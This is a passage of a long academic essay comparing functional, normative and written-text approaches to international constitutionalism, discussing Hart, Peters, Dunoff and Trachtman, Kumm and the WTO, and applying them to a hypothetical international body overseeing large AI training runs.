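# International constitutionalism and the oversight of advanced AI: functional, normative and written-text approaches compared

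## What international constitutionalism is

International constitutionalism is the view that international law has, or should have, features that lawyers associate with the constitution of a state. Many writers call it global constitutionalism. Most writers on the subject are academic lawyers, and some are political scientists or philosophers. They disagree on many points, including how much of what they describe already exists.

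Constitutions belong to states. A people adopts one, or later generations suppose that it did. Lawyers call the authority to make a constitution constituent power. The document sets up a legislature, a government and courts, and officials enforce it throughout the territory. There is no world state, electorate or police force, so it is unclear at first what "constitution" could refer to above the level of the state.

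Scholars usually apply the idea of a constitution to international law by looking at what state constitutions do, as the international lawyer Anne Peters does in *The constitutionalist reconstruction of international law* (2006). State constitutions create political institutions and define their powers, determine who counts as a member, set out how members relate to the whole, and regulate how the institutions make law, settle conflicts and enforce decisions. International law has rules on all of these matters, though Peters concedes that many are rudimentary. If those rules count as constitutional law, a constitution does not require a state and perhaps does not require a single document, and a body of law can be more or less constitution-like. Peters also concedes that this reading is partly an academic construction, and she denies that it implies a world state.

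*The Merits of Global Constitutionalism* (Peters, 2009) distinguishes *constitutionalization*, the process by which constitutional features gradually emerge in international law, from *constitutionalism*, an agenda whose supporters want principles such as the rule of law, checks and balances and human rights to apply internationally. Someone can accept that the process is real but regret it, like a diplomat who wishes trade tribunals had not acquired court-like powers. Others might support the agenda even if no such process were under way. In practice, description and advocacy overlap. On the page for her research programme, *Global Constitutionalism and Global Governance*, at the Max Planck Institute for Comparative Public Law and International Law, Peters admits a blurry zone between them, because many treaty texts are vague and any description of them involves choices about what to count.

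### Rules about rules

The British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart provided a more exact vocabulary in *The Concept of Law* (1961). He distinguished primary rules, which require people to do or not do certain things, from secondary rules, which are rules about primary rules. In a treaty against nuclear testing, the ban is a primary rule, and the clause on how many states must ratify an amendment is a secondary rule.

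Hart explained the need for secondary rules by imagining a community without any. If its members disagree over whether something is a rule, they have no text or official to consult. If circumstances change, they can only wait for habits to grow or decay. If two of them dispute whether someone broke an admitted rule, the quarrel can go on indefinitely. Hart called these defects uncertainty, static character and inefficiency, and he matched each with a remedy:

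- A *rule of recognition* supplies the test of what counts as law. It can be as simple as a list on a monument, so long as people treat the list as conclusive. In a modern state it ranks several sources, with statute above custom.
- *Rules of change* empower some person or body to make new rules and repeal old ones.
- *Rules of adjudication* empower someone to determine with authority whether a breach has occurred.

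Hart distinguished the lack of authoritative judgment from the lack of organised punishment. He thought the lack of judgment was the more serious defect, since many societies found ways to settle disputes long before they centralised sanctions. His view is relevant to international law, where the lack of a police force tends to get the attention.

Stone Sweet (2009), in *Constitutionalism, Legal Pluralism, and International Regimes*, defines a constitution as the higher-order rules that govern how all lower rules are made, applied, enforced and interpreted. This is close to Hart's definition of secondary rules. Stone Sweet argues that most accepted meanings of "constitution" fit at least some international regimes.

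Hart accepted that international law was law and that it bound states, but he concluded that its rules formed a set and not a system. It had no legislature, no courts with compulsory jurisdiction, no centrally organised sanctions, and arguably no rule of recognition that tied its rules together. Commentators still disagree about which of these gaps led him to that conclusion. Lefkowitz (2017), in *What Makes a Social Order Primitive?*, emphasises the lack of a division of labour in identifying, changing, applying and enforcing the law. Haque (2021), in *International Law: System or Set?*, a post on the blog EJIL: Talk!, thinks Hart's complaint was that states shared no general test of validity. Haque also thinks they could adopt one without building new institutions. For example, if states accepted that any treaty which two-thirds of them ratify binds them all, they would have general legislation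 without a standing legislature.

Others think Hart got the facts wrong. Waldron (2013), in *International Law: 'A Relatively Small and Unimportant' Part of Jurisprudence*, calls Hart's remarks on the absence of secondary rules "quite unjustified". Payandeh (2010), in *The Concept of International Law in the Jurisprudence of H.L.A. Hart*, objects to Hart's method, arguing that he should have asked whether international law's structures can perform the same functions as those of state law, not whether it resembles state law in form. Pavel (2018), in *Is International Law a Hartian Legal System?*, points out that international law has grown a great deal since Hart wrote.

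The critics seem right on the narrow point that international law has secondary rules. The law of treaties is a body of such rules, since it governs how states create, alter and end their obligations. But this does not answer Lefkowitz's version of the doubt, because no body makes law for all states on all subjects and no court can hear every dispute. Secondary rules are extensive inside some organisations, above all the European Union, but sparse in general international law.

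### Consent, and what stands above it

In general international law the main rule of change is consent. The Permanent Court of International Justice, the predecessor of the International Court of Justice, gave the classic statement of this principle in the *Lotus* case of 1927. In the passage Payandeh quotes, the court said that the rules binding states come from their own free will, as expressed in treaties or generally accepted usage. A treaty therefore binds the states that join it. Custom binds more widely because it grows out of general practice that states accept as law, but it too depends on what states do and tolerate.

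*Jus cogens* norms are those from which no treaty may depart, such as the ban on genocide. A treaty that conflicts with one is void. The International Law Commission, the UN's expert body for codifying international law, applies the same idea to custom. Haque reports that a customary rule cannot arise if it conflicts with an existing *jus cogens* norm, and that it ceases to exist if it conflicts with a new one.

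Unlike jus cogens, which protects certain norms because of their content, whatever their source, Article 103 of the UN Charter gives priority to obligations because they arise under the Charter. When a state's Charter obligations, including its duty to carry out Security Council decisions, conflict with its obligations under another treaty, the Charter obligations prevail. The other treaty stays in force and yields only to the extent of the conflict.

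That duty makes the Council the strongest institution in the system. It has fifteen members, and it can bind every UN member on matters of peace and security if nine of them vote in favour and none of the five permanent members uses its veto. Every member state has a seat and a vote in the General Assembly, but the Assembly can only make recommendations, except on the UN's internal affairs, chiefly its budget. The International Court of Justice decides disputes between states that have accepted its jurisdiction, and its judgments bind only the parties to the case. It also gives non-binding advisory opinions when authorised UN bodies ask for them. In Hart's terms, the Council is a little like a legislature, though most states have no seat on it, and the Court is like a judge who can hear a case only if the defendant consents.

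### Kelsen, Verdross and the revival

The constitutional vocabulary is older than the UN. The Austrian jurist Hans Kelsen held that every legal norm takes its validity from a higher one, until the chain ends in a basic norm, or *Grundnorm*, which lawyers have to presuppose. In international law, he held, the basic norm is the one that makes custom a source of law. H. L. A. Hart thought this basic norm added nothing to the fact that states accept certain rules as binding.

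Kelsen's student Alfred Verdross called the top of this pyramid a constitution. *Alfred Verdross as a Founding Father of International Constitutionalism?* (Kleinlein, 2012) traces how his idea of it changed. In *The Constitution of the International Legal Community* (1926), Verdross used the word to express that international law was a coherent order rather than a collection of fragments. This constitution was mostly structural rules about who has jurisdiction over what and how states make law. By 1973 he had added a good deal of substantive content, including the ban on the use of force and, if states generally accepted it, the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968.

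The UN Charter came between those dates, in 1945. Writing about Article 103 in 1954, Verdross described the Charter as taking on the character of a basic law for the whole international community, but added that its supremacy ultimately depended on the good faith of the great powers. This is a large concession from someone later constitutionalists cite as their forerunner. Kleinlein also notes that Verdross had little reason to ask how anyone could justify the authority that international bodies exercise, a question his successors ask constantly.

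International constitutionalism became a popular subject only after the collapse of the socialist bloc. Optimism was part of the reason, as critics point out. But globalization had also given states more to settle through international bodies, and national constitutions lost some control over each matter that moved there.

Lawyers also worried about fragmentation, their term for the growth of international law in specialised regimes for trade, the environment, human rights and criminal justice, each with its own treaties, institutions and priorities. Bongiovanni (2014), in *Global Constitutionalism and Legal Theory*, collects examples of what this can lead to. Chile and the European Community took a dispute over swordfish both to the World Trade Organization and to the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea. The International Court of Justice and the criminal tribunal for the former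 Yugoslavia reached different answers on responsibility for the acts of irregular forces.

Constitutionalists proposed ranking legal norms in a hierarchy to resolve such conflicts. In 2006, a study group of the International Law Commission concluded that international law was already a system, with jus cogens at the top but no general ranking of treaty over custom, and that lawyers could avoid or resolve conflicts by applying general considerations in context. If that is right, fragmentation is a weaker argument for a world constitution than it seems. In another article, Kleinlein observed that constitutional talk had been quite fashionable not long before, but that most international lawyers now took a reserved or even critical view of it.

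### How the versions relate

Several scholars have tried to classify this literature, though they have not all classified the same thing. Wiener, Lang, Tully and colleagues (2012), in *Global Constitutionalism: Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law*, group scholars by whether they mainly want to "map" constitutional developments or to "shape" them. In their scheme, functionalists map these developments by studying how organisations such as the World Trade Organization acquire procedures for making rules. Jeffrey Dunoff and Joel Trachtman, two leading functionalists, call their own approach largely taxonomic. The normative school tries to shape developments by holding international practice to constitutional standards and proposing reforms. Pluralists do both, and they typically doubt that the modern liberal constitution is a safe model for a world with many constitutional traditions.

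Christine Schwöbel's 2011 book *Global Constitutionalism in International Legal Perspective* sorts the ideas into four dimensions. Social constitutionalism starts from the idea of an international community. Institutional constitutionalism is about where power lies and how institutions organise it. Normative constitutionalism is about norms with a special, higher status, and analogical constitutionalism is based on analogies from domestic or European constitutions to the international case.

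The legal theorist Mattias Kumm, whose scheme Bongiovanni summarises, sorts features of the law itself into formal, functional and substantive ones. Formal features, such as jus cogens and Article 103 of the UN Charter, concern hierarchy. Functional features include treaties that serve as charters for complex organisations. Substantive features include human rights obligations and the courts in which individuals can invoke them.

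For designing a new institution, it is more useful to distinguish three variants by what they would require of it. The functional variant concerns whether constitutional rules enable, limit or supplement lawmaking. It corresponds closely to the functionalist school and overlaps with Schwöbel's institutional dimension. The normative variant uses human rights, the rule of law and democracy as standards for judging international power, so it includes much of the normative school and Kumm's substantive features. The global-text variant calls for one written document for the world order, either a revised UN Charter or a new text.

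This matching is approximate, and none of these authors makes it. The global-text variant has no category of its own in any of their schemes. Wiener and colleagues include it in the normative school, which they describe as sharply split between supporters and opponents of a global constitution. That split is a good reason to treat the variant separately, since someone can want every international body to respect human rights and still think a single global text useless or dangerous. Pluralist arguments can apply to all three variants, most obviously as a warning against a single text.

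These approaches overlap, and Wiener and colleagues name Peters and Kumm as scholars who combine two perspectives. Jus cogens, for example, is constitutional on the functional view because it limits what states can make into law, and on the normative view because it protects people from what states might otherwise agree to do to them. The drafter of a world constitution would presumably write it into the text. Supporters of all three approaches can welcome the same norm, and their disagreement has practical consequences only when someone has to build an institution, because a procedure that makes rules quickly may satisfy a functionalist but alarm anyone who judges it by democratic standards. Advanced AI raises this problem because an international body with the power to license, inspect or suspend the training of large AI systems would need rules on who may change its rules, who may overturn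 its decisions and which states it can bind.

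## Functional constitutionalism and rules for making rules

Jeffrey Dunoff and Joel Trachtman, American trade lawyers at Temple and Tufts, developed a leading version of functional constitutionalism through a three-year project with a dozen scholars. In *A Functional Approach to Global Constitutionalism*, Dunoff and Trachtman (2008) complained that writers on the subject defined their terms loosely, substituted advocacy for scholarship and tended to study one kind of regime at a time. They proposed starting from the purposes that constitutional rules serve.

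The usual alternative is to define a constitution by a set of necessary and sufficient conditions. Bongiovanni explains why the two authors distrust this approach. A strict definition becomes a checklist by which an organisation either has a constitution or does not, and scholars end up arguing about the word. A loose definition covers almost anything. If "constitutional" instead describes a type of rule, an organisation can have many or few such rules, and can be strong in some kinds and weak in others.

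The approach also excludes a great deal, because it treats rules that restrict what states do at home as ordinary international law, however important they are. Suppose a treaty created an organisation to license, inspect and suspend large AI training runs. The duty to obtain a licence would be ordinary law, while the clause on who may change the amount of computing power above which a run needs a licence would be constitutional. Dunoff and Trachtman were not writing about AI, but their distinction applies to it fairly easily.

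### Three functions

The first function is to enable the production of international law. A treaty does this when it gives an institution the power to make further law, and Bongiovanni reports the Security Council as one example. Less than three weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001, the Council adopted Resolution 1373, which obliged all states to make the financing of terrorism a crime. Much of the content came from a 1999 convention that was not yet in force because too few states had ratified it. Dunoff and Trachtman call law of this kind "secondary international law", which is confusing, because Hart's secondary rules correspond to the UN Charter clauses that give the Council its power, not to the resolutions it passes.

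Other rules constrain how international law is made, often alongside the rules that enable it. Article 24 of the Charter gives the Council primary responsibility for peace and security, but also requires it to act in accordance with the purposes and principles of the UN. The principle of subsidiarity has a similar role in the European Union. Outside its exclusive powers, the Union may act only where member states cannot achieve the aim well enough themselves. Subsidiarity protects states, while other constraints, such as much of jus cogens, protect individuals.

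The third function is to supplement national constitutions that globalization has weakened. In *Solange* ("as long as"), decided in 1974, the German Federal Constitutional Court ruled that it would test European Community law against German constitutional rights as long as the Community had no adequate protection of its own. The European Court of Justice then developed its own review of fundamental rights, and in 1986 the German court largely stopped this testing. Germany's constitution had weakened only in that it had less control over decisions that had moved to Brussels, and European rights review made up for part of that loss.

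Stone Sweet's definition of a constitution as higher-order rules, which he calls "meta-norms", has no obvious place for this third function. He puts states and international regimes on a single continuum. His definition is useful for testing whether a regime's rules are complete. For example, a fisheries commission that sets quotas by vote but has no procedure for disputes about them would have only some of the meta-norms it needs. But the test covers only the regime's own rules, while the supplementing function also requires examining what national parliaments and courts have lost.

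### Why states would want such rules

Dunoff and Trachtman explain the demand for constitutional rules in economic terms. As trade and other contacts grow, states gain more from regulating them jointly, and so from rules that make joint regulation easier. Twenty states that settled a question in pairs would need 190 negotiations. A standing institution can settle it once for all of them, and can settle the next question without a new treaty.

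A state that delegates decisions to a majority vote can be outvoted, but requiring more states to agree makes decisions harder to reach. Trachtman's *The WTO Constitution* draws on constitutional economics, the field associated with the economist James Buchanan, who formalized this trade-off with Gordon Tullock in *The Calculus of Consent* (1962). Let *k* be the number of members, out of *n*, who must agree before a decision binds everyone. The cost of reaching agreement, *D(k)*, rises with *k*, steeply near unanimity because each remaining holdout can demand a concession. The expected cost of being outvoted, *E(k)*, falls as *k* rises and reaches zero when *k = n*. The best voting rule is the *k* that minimizes *D(k) + E(k)*.

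By this reasoning, the best size of majority depends on the subject. States might accept a simple majority on the format of inspection reports but insist on near-unanimity before anyone can shut down a national laboratory. This helps less in explaining the rules that states actually adopt, because *E(k)* differs between states. A powerful state that can get most of what it wants by bargaining has little to gain from majority voting, and may join only if it gets a veto, as the five permanent members of the Security Council did.

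In his preface to the project's 2009 book, Dunoff and Trachtman's *Ruling the World?*, Thomas Franck gave a different reason for wanting a constitution. He argued that an institution with a constitution can grow through its own practice, without formal amendment. The Charter bars the UN from intervening in matters "essentially within the domestic jurisdiction of any state", yet the Security Council came to treat apartheid in South Africa and the collapse of order in Somalia as within its authority, and states accepted this. Franck thought such growth was tolerable only because an independent legal body could check it.

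His contrast between constitutions and ordinary treaties seems overdrawn, because the general law of treaties already requires interpreters of any treaty to take account of how the parties have applied it. But he identified the main bargain of the functional approach: states can safely give an institution room to make rules if they also give someone the power to enforce its limits.

### The mechanisms and the matrix

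Dunoff and Trachtman connect the three functions to mechanisms familiar from state constitutions. Their summary names six: allocation of legislative authority, supremacy, stability, fundamental rights, judicial review and accountability. Bongiovanni counts seven, because authority can be divided horizontally, among an institution's organs, or vertically, between the institution and its members.

*Allocation* determines who may make which rules. The Charter gives separate chapters to the General Assembly, the Security Council, the Economic and Social Council and the International Court of Justice, but the division of responsibilities changes over time. Franck noted that the Trusteeship Council and a committee of the Assembly were once responsible for administering territories in transition, and that the Security Council has increasingly taken over this role.

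*Supremacy* determines which rule prevails in a conflict, as Article 103 does for the Charter. It can be less settled in practice than on paper. The European Court of Justice has held since *Costa v ENEL* in 1964 that European law prevails over national law. *Against Bidimensional Supremacy in EU Constitutionalism* describes a view on which supremacy also depends on national supreme courts, because European law takes full effect only when they accept it, and they claim the authority to make the final decision.

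*Stability* means that constitutional rules are harder to change than ordinary ones. This protects those who lose a vote from having the voting rules changed against them, but it also makes mistakes harder to correct. *Fundamental rights* prevent any majority from choosing certain outcomes. *Judicial review* lets a court enforce the other limits, and *accountability* gives the people or states affected some power over those who decide.

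The same mechanism, such as judicial review, can both constrain and enable. A court constrains an institution when it annuls one of that institution's acts, but Bongiovanni lists *Costa* under enabling because rulings like it distribute the power to make rules between national and European bodies.

Dunoff and Trachtman end with a "constitutional matrix" that records which functions and mechanisms are present in which regimes. The table below covers the mechanisms for four of those regimes. Its entries are reconstructed, mostly from the founding treaties, and Dunoff and Trachtman might have filled in some of them differently.

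| Mechanism | United Nations | European Union | World Trade Organization | Human rights regime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allocation of legislative authority | The Security Council can bind members on peace and security; the Assembly mostly recommends | Parliament and Council legislate within the powers that the treaties confer | Members make rules jointly, in practice by consensus | States write the treaties; courts and committees interpret them |
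| Supremacy | Charter obligations prevail over other treaties | The Court of Justice claims priority over national law; some national courts accept this with reservations | The founding agreement prevails over the trade agreements annexed to it, with no general priority over other treaties | The European Court of Human Rights asserts the Convention's priority over members' other treaties |
| Stability | Amendment needs two-thirds of members, including all five permanent Council members | Every member state must approve treaty changes | Two-thirds must accept most amendments, and all members a few core ones | Amendments need ratification, but states can leave some of the treaties |
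| Fundamental rights | A general commitment to promote human rights | A binding Charter of Fundamental Rights | No catalogue of rights; exceptions for aims such as public health | The main subject of the regime |
| Judicial review | Advisory opinions on request, with no power to annul | The Court of Justice can annul Union acts | Panels judge members' trade measures; no working appeal since December 2019 | Regional courts hear individuals' complaints against states |
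| Accountability | One state, one vote in the Assembly; permanent seats on the Council | Voters elect the Parliament, which can dismiss the Commission | Through members' governments | Mainly through states; a parliamentary assembly elects the judges of the European court |

The European Union has something substantial in every row. The UN has a strong supremacy clause but weak review, so Franck was generous to count it among the institutions that can curb their own growth.

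Human rights treaties are hard to classify under this scheme. They exist mainly to restrict how governments treat people at home, so they count as ordinary international law under Dunoff and Trachtman's test. They become constitutional where they limit what states can agree to in other treaties, or where they fill a gap that globalization has opened in a national constitution.

### The World Trade Organization as a test case

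The World Trade Organization (WTO) is a good test of the approach because the two authors had already disagreed about it. It dates from 1995, has more than 160 members and administers a large body of trade rules. Critics attacked its Director-General, Renato Ruggiero, when he used the word "constitution" for it in a 1998 speech in London.

Trachtman thinks the word is accurate in a technical sense, in which the Articles of Confederation were a constitution for the early United States. He compares people who argue about the WTO's constitution to the blind men in the fable, each of whom touches one part of an elephant and imagines a different animal. Trachtman (2006), in *The Constitutions of the WTO*, separates six parts:

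- an economic constitution, for transactions in authority between states;
- an "interfunctional" one, which reconciles trade with other values, such as health or the environment;
- a political one, which expresses the culture and democratic life of a people;
- a legal and judicial one, with rules for making and ranking other rules;
- a human rights one, which limits government;
- a redistributive one, which rests on social solidarity.

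Trachtman holds that the WTO has developed along some of these lines, and that gaps in the others are not a defect if states or general international law already perform those functions. The WTO has no system of welfare payments, for example, but its members can compensate workers who lose their jobs to imports. He calls this allocation "constitutional subsidiarity", which means assigning each constitutional function to the level where institutions can best perform it. When two constitutions cover the same function, a rule is needed to determine which one prevails, and Trachtman suggests adding "tertiary rules" to Hart's primary and secondary ones. The bargaining between the German and European courts over fundamental rights shows how such a rule can develop without being written down.

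Dunoff (2006) argues in *Constitutional Conceits* that neither the WTO's texts nor its practice show a constitutional entity. He asks why scholars keep debating features that do not exist, and suggests that international lawyers, anxious about their discipline, may be trying to borrow the authority of national constitutions. He reads all the leading accounts of WTO constitutionalism as attempts to channel or reduce the politics of world trade. Yet claiming that certain trade rules stand above politics is itself highly political and provokes the contest it was meant to prevent.

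Dunoff's first claim looks too strong if a constitution is just a set of rules about rules. The WTO agreement has clauses on voting, amendment and dispute settlement, so he must mean more than that by "constitution", and the two men were partly disagreeing about the word's meaning. They later wrote the framework together and contributed separate chapters on the WTO to the same book. The framework may have appealed to both because it lets scholars agree on which mechanisms the WTO has without agreeing on whether to call the result a constitution.

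Dunoff's second claim is empirical, and the history of the WTO's Appellate Body bears on it. When one WTO member complains about another, a panel decides the case, and either side can appeal to the Appellate Body on points of law. The body has seven seats and needs three members to hear an appeal. WTO members fill the seats by consensus, so any government can block an appointment. The United States complained for years, under presidents of both parties, that the body was creating obligations governments had never agreed to, and from 2017 it blocked every appointment. In December 2019 the terms of two of the last three members ended, and the body lost its quorum. The final member left in November 2020.

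Since then, a government that loses before a panel has been able to keep the panel's report from taking legal effect by appealing to a body with no members. In 2020 the European Union, China and more than a dozen others agreed to send appeals among themselves to arbitration, but the United States and India stayed out. Ministers promised in 2022 to have a fully working system by 2024 and missed the deadline. In 2025 the United States was still rejecting a proposal, supported by some 130 members, to start filling the body's seats.

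This supports Dunoff only in part. The United States objected to what the judges did, and there is little reason to think it would have objected less if scholars had never used the word "constitution". But the episode fits fairly well with his more general suspicion that taking a subject out of politics tends to bring the politics back in another form.

The functional framework helps to explain how it happened, though neither author makes this point. The WTO's founders gave its judges far more independence than its lawmakers. A ruling took effect unless every member, including the winner, opposed it, but changing the rules to correct a ruling required, in practice, everyone's agreement. A government that disliked the case law had hardly any way to change it, but because appointments required consensus, it could block new judges. In the matrix's terms, review was strong and lawmaking was weak,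 which a table recording only whether an institution has a court would not show.

The case also leaves a question open for the approach, because WTO panels mostly judge the trade measures of member states and do not review the acts of the WTO itself. If constraining states is a function of ordinary international law, then dispute settlement, the feature that writers on the WTO most often called constitutional, is constitutional only to the extent that its rulings add to the law or settle who may make it. Trachtman himself calls the usual legal emphasis on direct effect, supremacy and judicial review rather narrow.

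### An older functionalism

International lawyers used "functionalism" in a different sense long before 2009. *The shifting relationship between functionalism and global constitutionalism* (Dunoff, 2023) describes how, between the wars and just after 1945, people saw functionalism and constitutionalism as rival strategies for getting states to cooperate. Constitutionalists wanted to begin with a political framework, while functionalists wanted to begin with practical tasks, such as running railways or controlling disease, and build an agency for each.

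David Mitrany, a Romanian-born British scholar, was the best-known functionalist. In *Transatlantic Functionalism*, Lindseth traces Mitrany's thinking to the New Deal, the programme of new federal agencies that the United States created in response to the Depression. Mitrany expected the end of the Second World War to resemble America in 1933 on a larger scale. His approach gained a reputation for rule by experts, but Theiler (2022) argues in *International functionalism and democracy* that people without a strong common identity can still commit to meeting shared needs democratically.

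In the law of international organizations, functionalism became a doctrine about powers. States create an organization to perform a task, and it has the powers and legal immunities that the task requires. The doctrine works tolerably for the Universal Postal Union, whose task is to get mail across borders. In *Functionalism, constitutionalism and the United Nations*, Klabbers (2023) sees little to gain from applying it to the UN, which is not a functional agency. Many international lawyers therefore treat the UN, often without saying so, as the embodiment of global constitutionalism. Klabbers does not think that framework suits the UN particularly well either.

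The two kinds of functionalism can lead to different conclusions. Suppose the invented AI organisation wanted to inspect a data centre that its treaty did not mention. A lawyer applying the older doctrine would ask whether the organisation needed the inspection to do its job and, if so, would be inclined to find an implied power to inspect. Someone using Dunoff and Trachtman's framework would ask which clause enabled the organisation to extend its own powers, what limited that clause, and who could review the result. The older doctrine tends to favour the organisation, which can always argue that it needs more power to carry out a useful task.

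### Whether functions can tell a good constitution from a bad one

Critics can object that the newer approach describes constitutions without judging them. A treaty that let three governments write binding AI rules for everyone else would enable a good deal of lawmaking. If it also ranked those rules above all other treaties and were nearly impossible to amend, it would do well on supremacy and stability too. Assessing the treaty on these functions would not show whether anyone should want it.

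Functionalists can reply that the matrix has other rows. The same treaty would have nothing under rights, review or accountability, so an analyst would see at once that it enabled power without constraining it. In *NAFTA Chapter 11 as Supraconstitution*, Wood and Clarkson propose their own functional approach partly because they think confused methods and hidden value judgments have made constitutional analysis less effective for criticising transnational legal orders, and that a clearer method would make it more effective.

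The other reply is that a description should not judge whether constitutional rules are good. Trachtman says that constitutional structure has no value in itself and that more of it can be worse. He also warns that calling a rule constitutional can make it seem necessary and fixed when it is neither. Assuming in the description that constitutional rules are good would hide such cases.

This is a fair defence of the method, but it relies on a standard of judgement from outside the method. A blank cell under "accountability" is a criticism only to someone who already thinks that those with power should answer to the people they affect. Kotzur (2012), in *Overcoming Dichotomies*, seems to recognise this, since his version of a constitutional matrix considers criteria of constitutional quality alongside functions. The vocabulary is also not neutral in practice. Kumm (2009), in *The Cosmopolitan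 Turn in Constitutionalism*, describes and then rejects the sceptics' complaint that calling an international practice constitutional gives it authority it has not earned.

Trachtman judges constitutional rules by whether they help individuals achieve their preferences, which can be altruistic or aesthetic as well as material. This standard usefully puts people before states and institutions. But it provides little guidance on how to weigh one person's preferences against another's, and he declines to let human rights or political legitimacy override the calculation. If most people would feel safer under an inspection regime that searched a few researchers' homes without a warrant, his standard gives those researchers no firm basis for refusing.

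## Normative constitutionalism and the legitimacy of international power

Normative constitutionalists would say those researchers have a right to refuse. In most democracies the police need a warrant to search a home, because a search is a serious intrusion whoever carries it out. If that is the reason for the warrant, an inspector from an international organisation needs one too.

Constitutionalism began in the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries as a movement to put monarchs under the law. Peters, in *The constitutionalist reconstruction of international law*, calls it a reaction to domination by other people, which people everywhere have experienced. On that view, constitutional standards apply to power over people in general, and the state was only the first place where anyone managed to impose them.

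### Why consent is no longer enough

On the traditional view, international law needs no such standards because states consent to it. *The Legitimacy of International Law* (Kumm 2004) explains why consent was once enough. During the Cold War, citizens of Western democracies encountered effective international law mainly through treaties on subjects such as mail, aviation and consulates. These treaties imposed fairly specific duties, and parliaments could control the governments that accepted them. Few international courts had compulsory jurisdiction, so states largely interpreted the rules for themselves.

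Kumm thinks this arrangement broke down in the fifteen years after the Cold War. Treaties began to cover matters that parliaments used to decide, such as consumer protection and money laundering. Many treaties set up bodies that define members' obligations later, so states join without knowing what duties will follow. International tribunals multiplied, which left governments less freedom to interpret the rules themselves. Consent also means little when a state faces a take-it-or-leave-it treaty and has no realistic way to stay out. In Kumm's account, national parliaments and the people who elect them lose the most.

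Even a government's full consent would not settle whether international power over its people is legitimate, because constitutional rights exist partly to protect people from what their own government has agreed to. The usual example is the Security Council's terrorism sanctions. For years, a committee of governments could have a person's bank accounts frozen in every member state without a hearing. A national ministry that did this on its own authority would probably lose in court.

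Anyone who wants lower standards for international bodies has to explain why an act needs less justification when the fifteen governments on the UN Security Council take it together than when one government takes it alone. They might argue that peace is fragile and the Council has to act quickly, but governments make much the same argument at home during emergencies, and courts usually keep the standards and apply them more leniently.

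### Peters on making up the loss

Peters gave this line of thought its best-known form in another 2006 article, *Compensatory Constitutionalism*. She starts from the premise that state constitutions are meant to regulate all public power exercised in a country. They no longer do, because globalization has moved so many decisions to international bodies, and a country can now lose constitutional protection without amending a word of its constitution. She concludes that keeping the old level of protection requires building some of it internationally, and that only the national and international levels together can now provide all of it.

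Dunoff and Trachtman also say that international rules can supplement weakened national constitutions, but they offer this as a description, while Peters treats it as a reason to act. Suppose a parliament used to set pesticide limits after public hearings, and a treaty commission now sets them in closed session. To compensate, the commission would have to hold hearings, publish its reasons and give people a way to complain.

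International bodies can grant hearings and rights fairly easily, but they cannot easily hold elections. Kumm describes citizens as caught in a double bind, because national elections decide less than they once did and no comparable democratic institutions exist above the state. Peters replies to critics of this democratic gap that global governance has democratic deficits whether or not anyone describes it in constitutional language, and that this language exposes the deficits and suggests remedies. That is fair, but it does more to identify the deficits than to fix them. Her argument also assumes that the decision has already moved to the international level, but in the pesticide case the best remedy might be to return it to parliament.

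National and international constitutional law will sometimes conflict. International law does not accept a national constitution as an excuse for breaking a treaty, while many national constitutional courts put their own constitution first. Each position is correct under its own system's rules, and no court has authority over both systems. Peters therefore proposes that courts weigh the conflicting norms by their substance rather than by the rank of the texts that contain them. The Swiss constitution banned absinthe for most of the twentieth century, and few people would want a clause like that to override a treaty protecting refugees. Equally, a fundamental right should prevail over a technical treaty rule, whichever text contains the right.

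Balancing still leaves no higher body to settle disagreements. A constitutional court and a trade panel could weigh the same interests in good faith and reach opposite results, and a fixed ranking of norms would at least be easier to predict. But balancing requires each court to explain why its norm matters more in the case at hand, rather than simply point out that the norm is in its own constitution or treaty.

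### Kumm's framework

Kumm gives courts and citizens a more structured way to do the weighing. He asks when the citizens of a constitutional democracy should regard themselves as bound by a rule made elsewhere. He starts with legality. A rule's status as international law is already a reason to comply, even for a majority that thinks the rule mistaken. States disagree deeply and could hardly cooperate if each obeyed only the rules it liked. Law also gives weak states some protection from strong ones, and makes it harder for a president or prime minister to claim unchecked discretion in foreign affairs.

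This is a presumption, and a serious enough failing on any of three other counts can rebut it:

- *Subsidiarity.* Kumm extends this principle from the European Union to international law in general, so it is not enough that a rule is good policy. Except where minimum human rights are at stake, supporters have to point to a collective action problem, such as pollution that crosses borders or a race between states to lower their standards. They then have to show that solving it is worth the loss of local control.
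- *Procedure.* The people who made the rule should have worked openly, let those affected take part and remained answerable to them. Kumm does not require elections, because democracies already leave many important decisions to unelected regulators and constitutional courts.
- *Outcome.* Only grave injustice or a very costly inefficiency counts. Law exists to settle disagreements about policy, and it could not do so if everyone who disliked a result were free to ignore it.

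Kumm illustrates subsidiarity with two imaginary Security Council resolutions. The first, set in 2010, caps carbon dioxide emissions. A reformed Council has passed it by a large majority, but a narrow, stable majority in the United States prefers looser limits because its own cost-benefit analysis favours adapting to a warmer climate. Kumm sides with the Council. American emissions, which he put at about a quarter of the world's total, affect people in Bangladesh who have no vote in American elections, so the national process is defective, however democratic it is. The second resolution sets standards for local air quality. Kumm holds that the Council should not regulate pollution that stays inside one country, even if its standards are better than the national ones.

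The carbon example is helpful because critics usually assume that democratic legitimacy always favours the national side. Kumm goes further in his later chapter on cosmopolitan constitutionalism and treats the *absence* of international rules as a problem of legitimacy. International law generally lets states do whatever it does not forbid, including harming outsiders without compensating them.

Kumm does not discuss AI, but his questions can be applied to a decision by the invented AI organisation. Suppose the organisation suspends a company's training run, and the company asks a national court to let the run continue. The judges think the inspectors exaggerated the danger, but disagreeing with the outcome counts for little by itself. They should presume that the suspension binds their country and then ask whether the danger could spread abroad. If the finished system could help criminals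 break into computers anywhere, there is a strong reason to decide the matter internationally, and the judges should mainly check whether the company saw the evidence and had a chance to answer it. If the inspectors' only complaint was that the system gave bad advice on local tax law, the judges would have good grounds to refuse to enforce the suspension.

Kumm's framework is hardest to apply when the danger is international but the hearing was a sham. There are then strong considerations on both sides and no formula for weighing them. Kumm accepts this, and claims only that his principles lead people to ask the right questions. The presumption helps a little, since it determines who has to produce an argument. It also gives a court options besides obeying or refusing, such as reading the decision narrowly or asking for better reasons before enforcing it.

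Kumm's framework has a gap that matters more for AI than for most subjects. He writes for citizens of liberal constitutional democracies and asks what they may refuse in the name of self-government. This is less useful to a treaty organisation that also needs China to take part, because China's government cannot object that a decision overrides its voters.

### De Wet's value system

Balancing and presumptions both require judges to decide which values are important, and states do not all share the same values. Erika de Wet looks for the important values in law that states have already made. *The emerging international constitutional order* (De Wet, 2007) describes a set of fundamental substantive and structural norms that together form a supreme legal framework.

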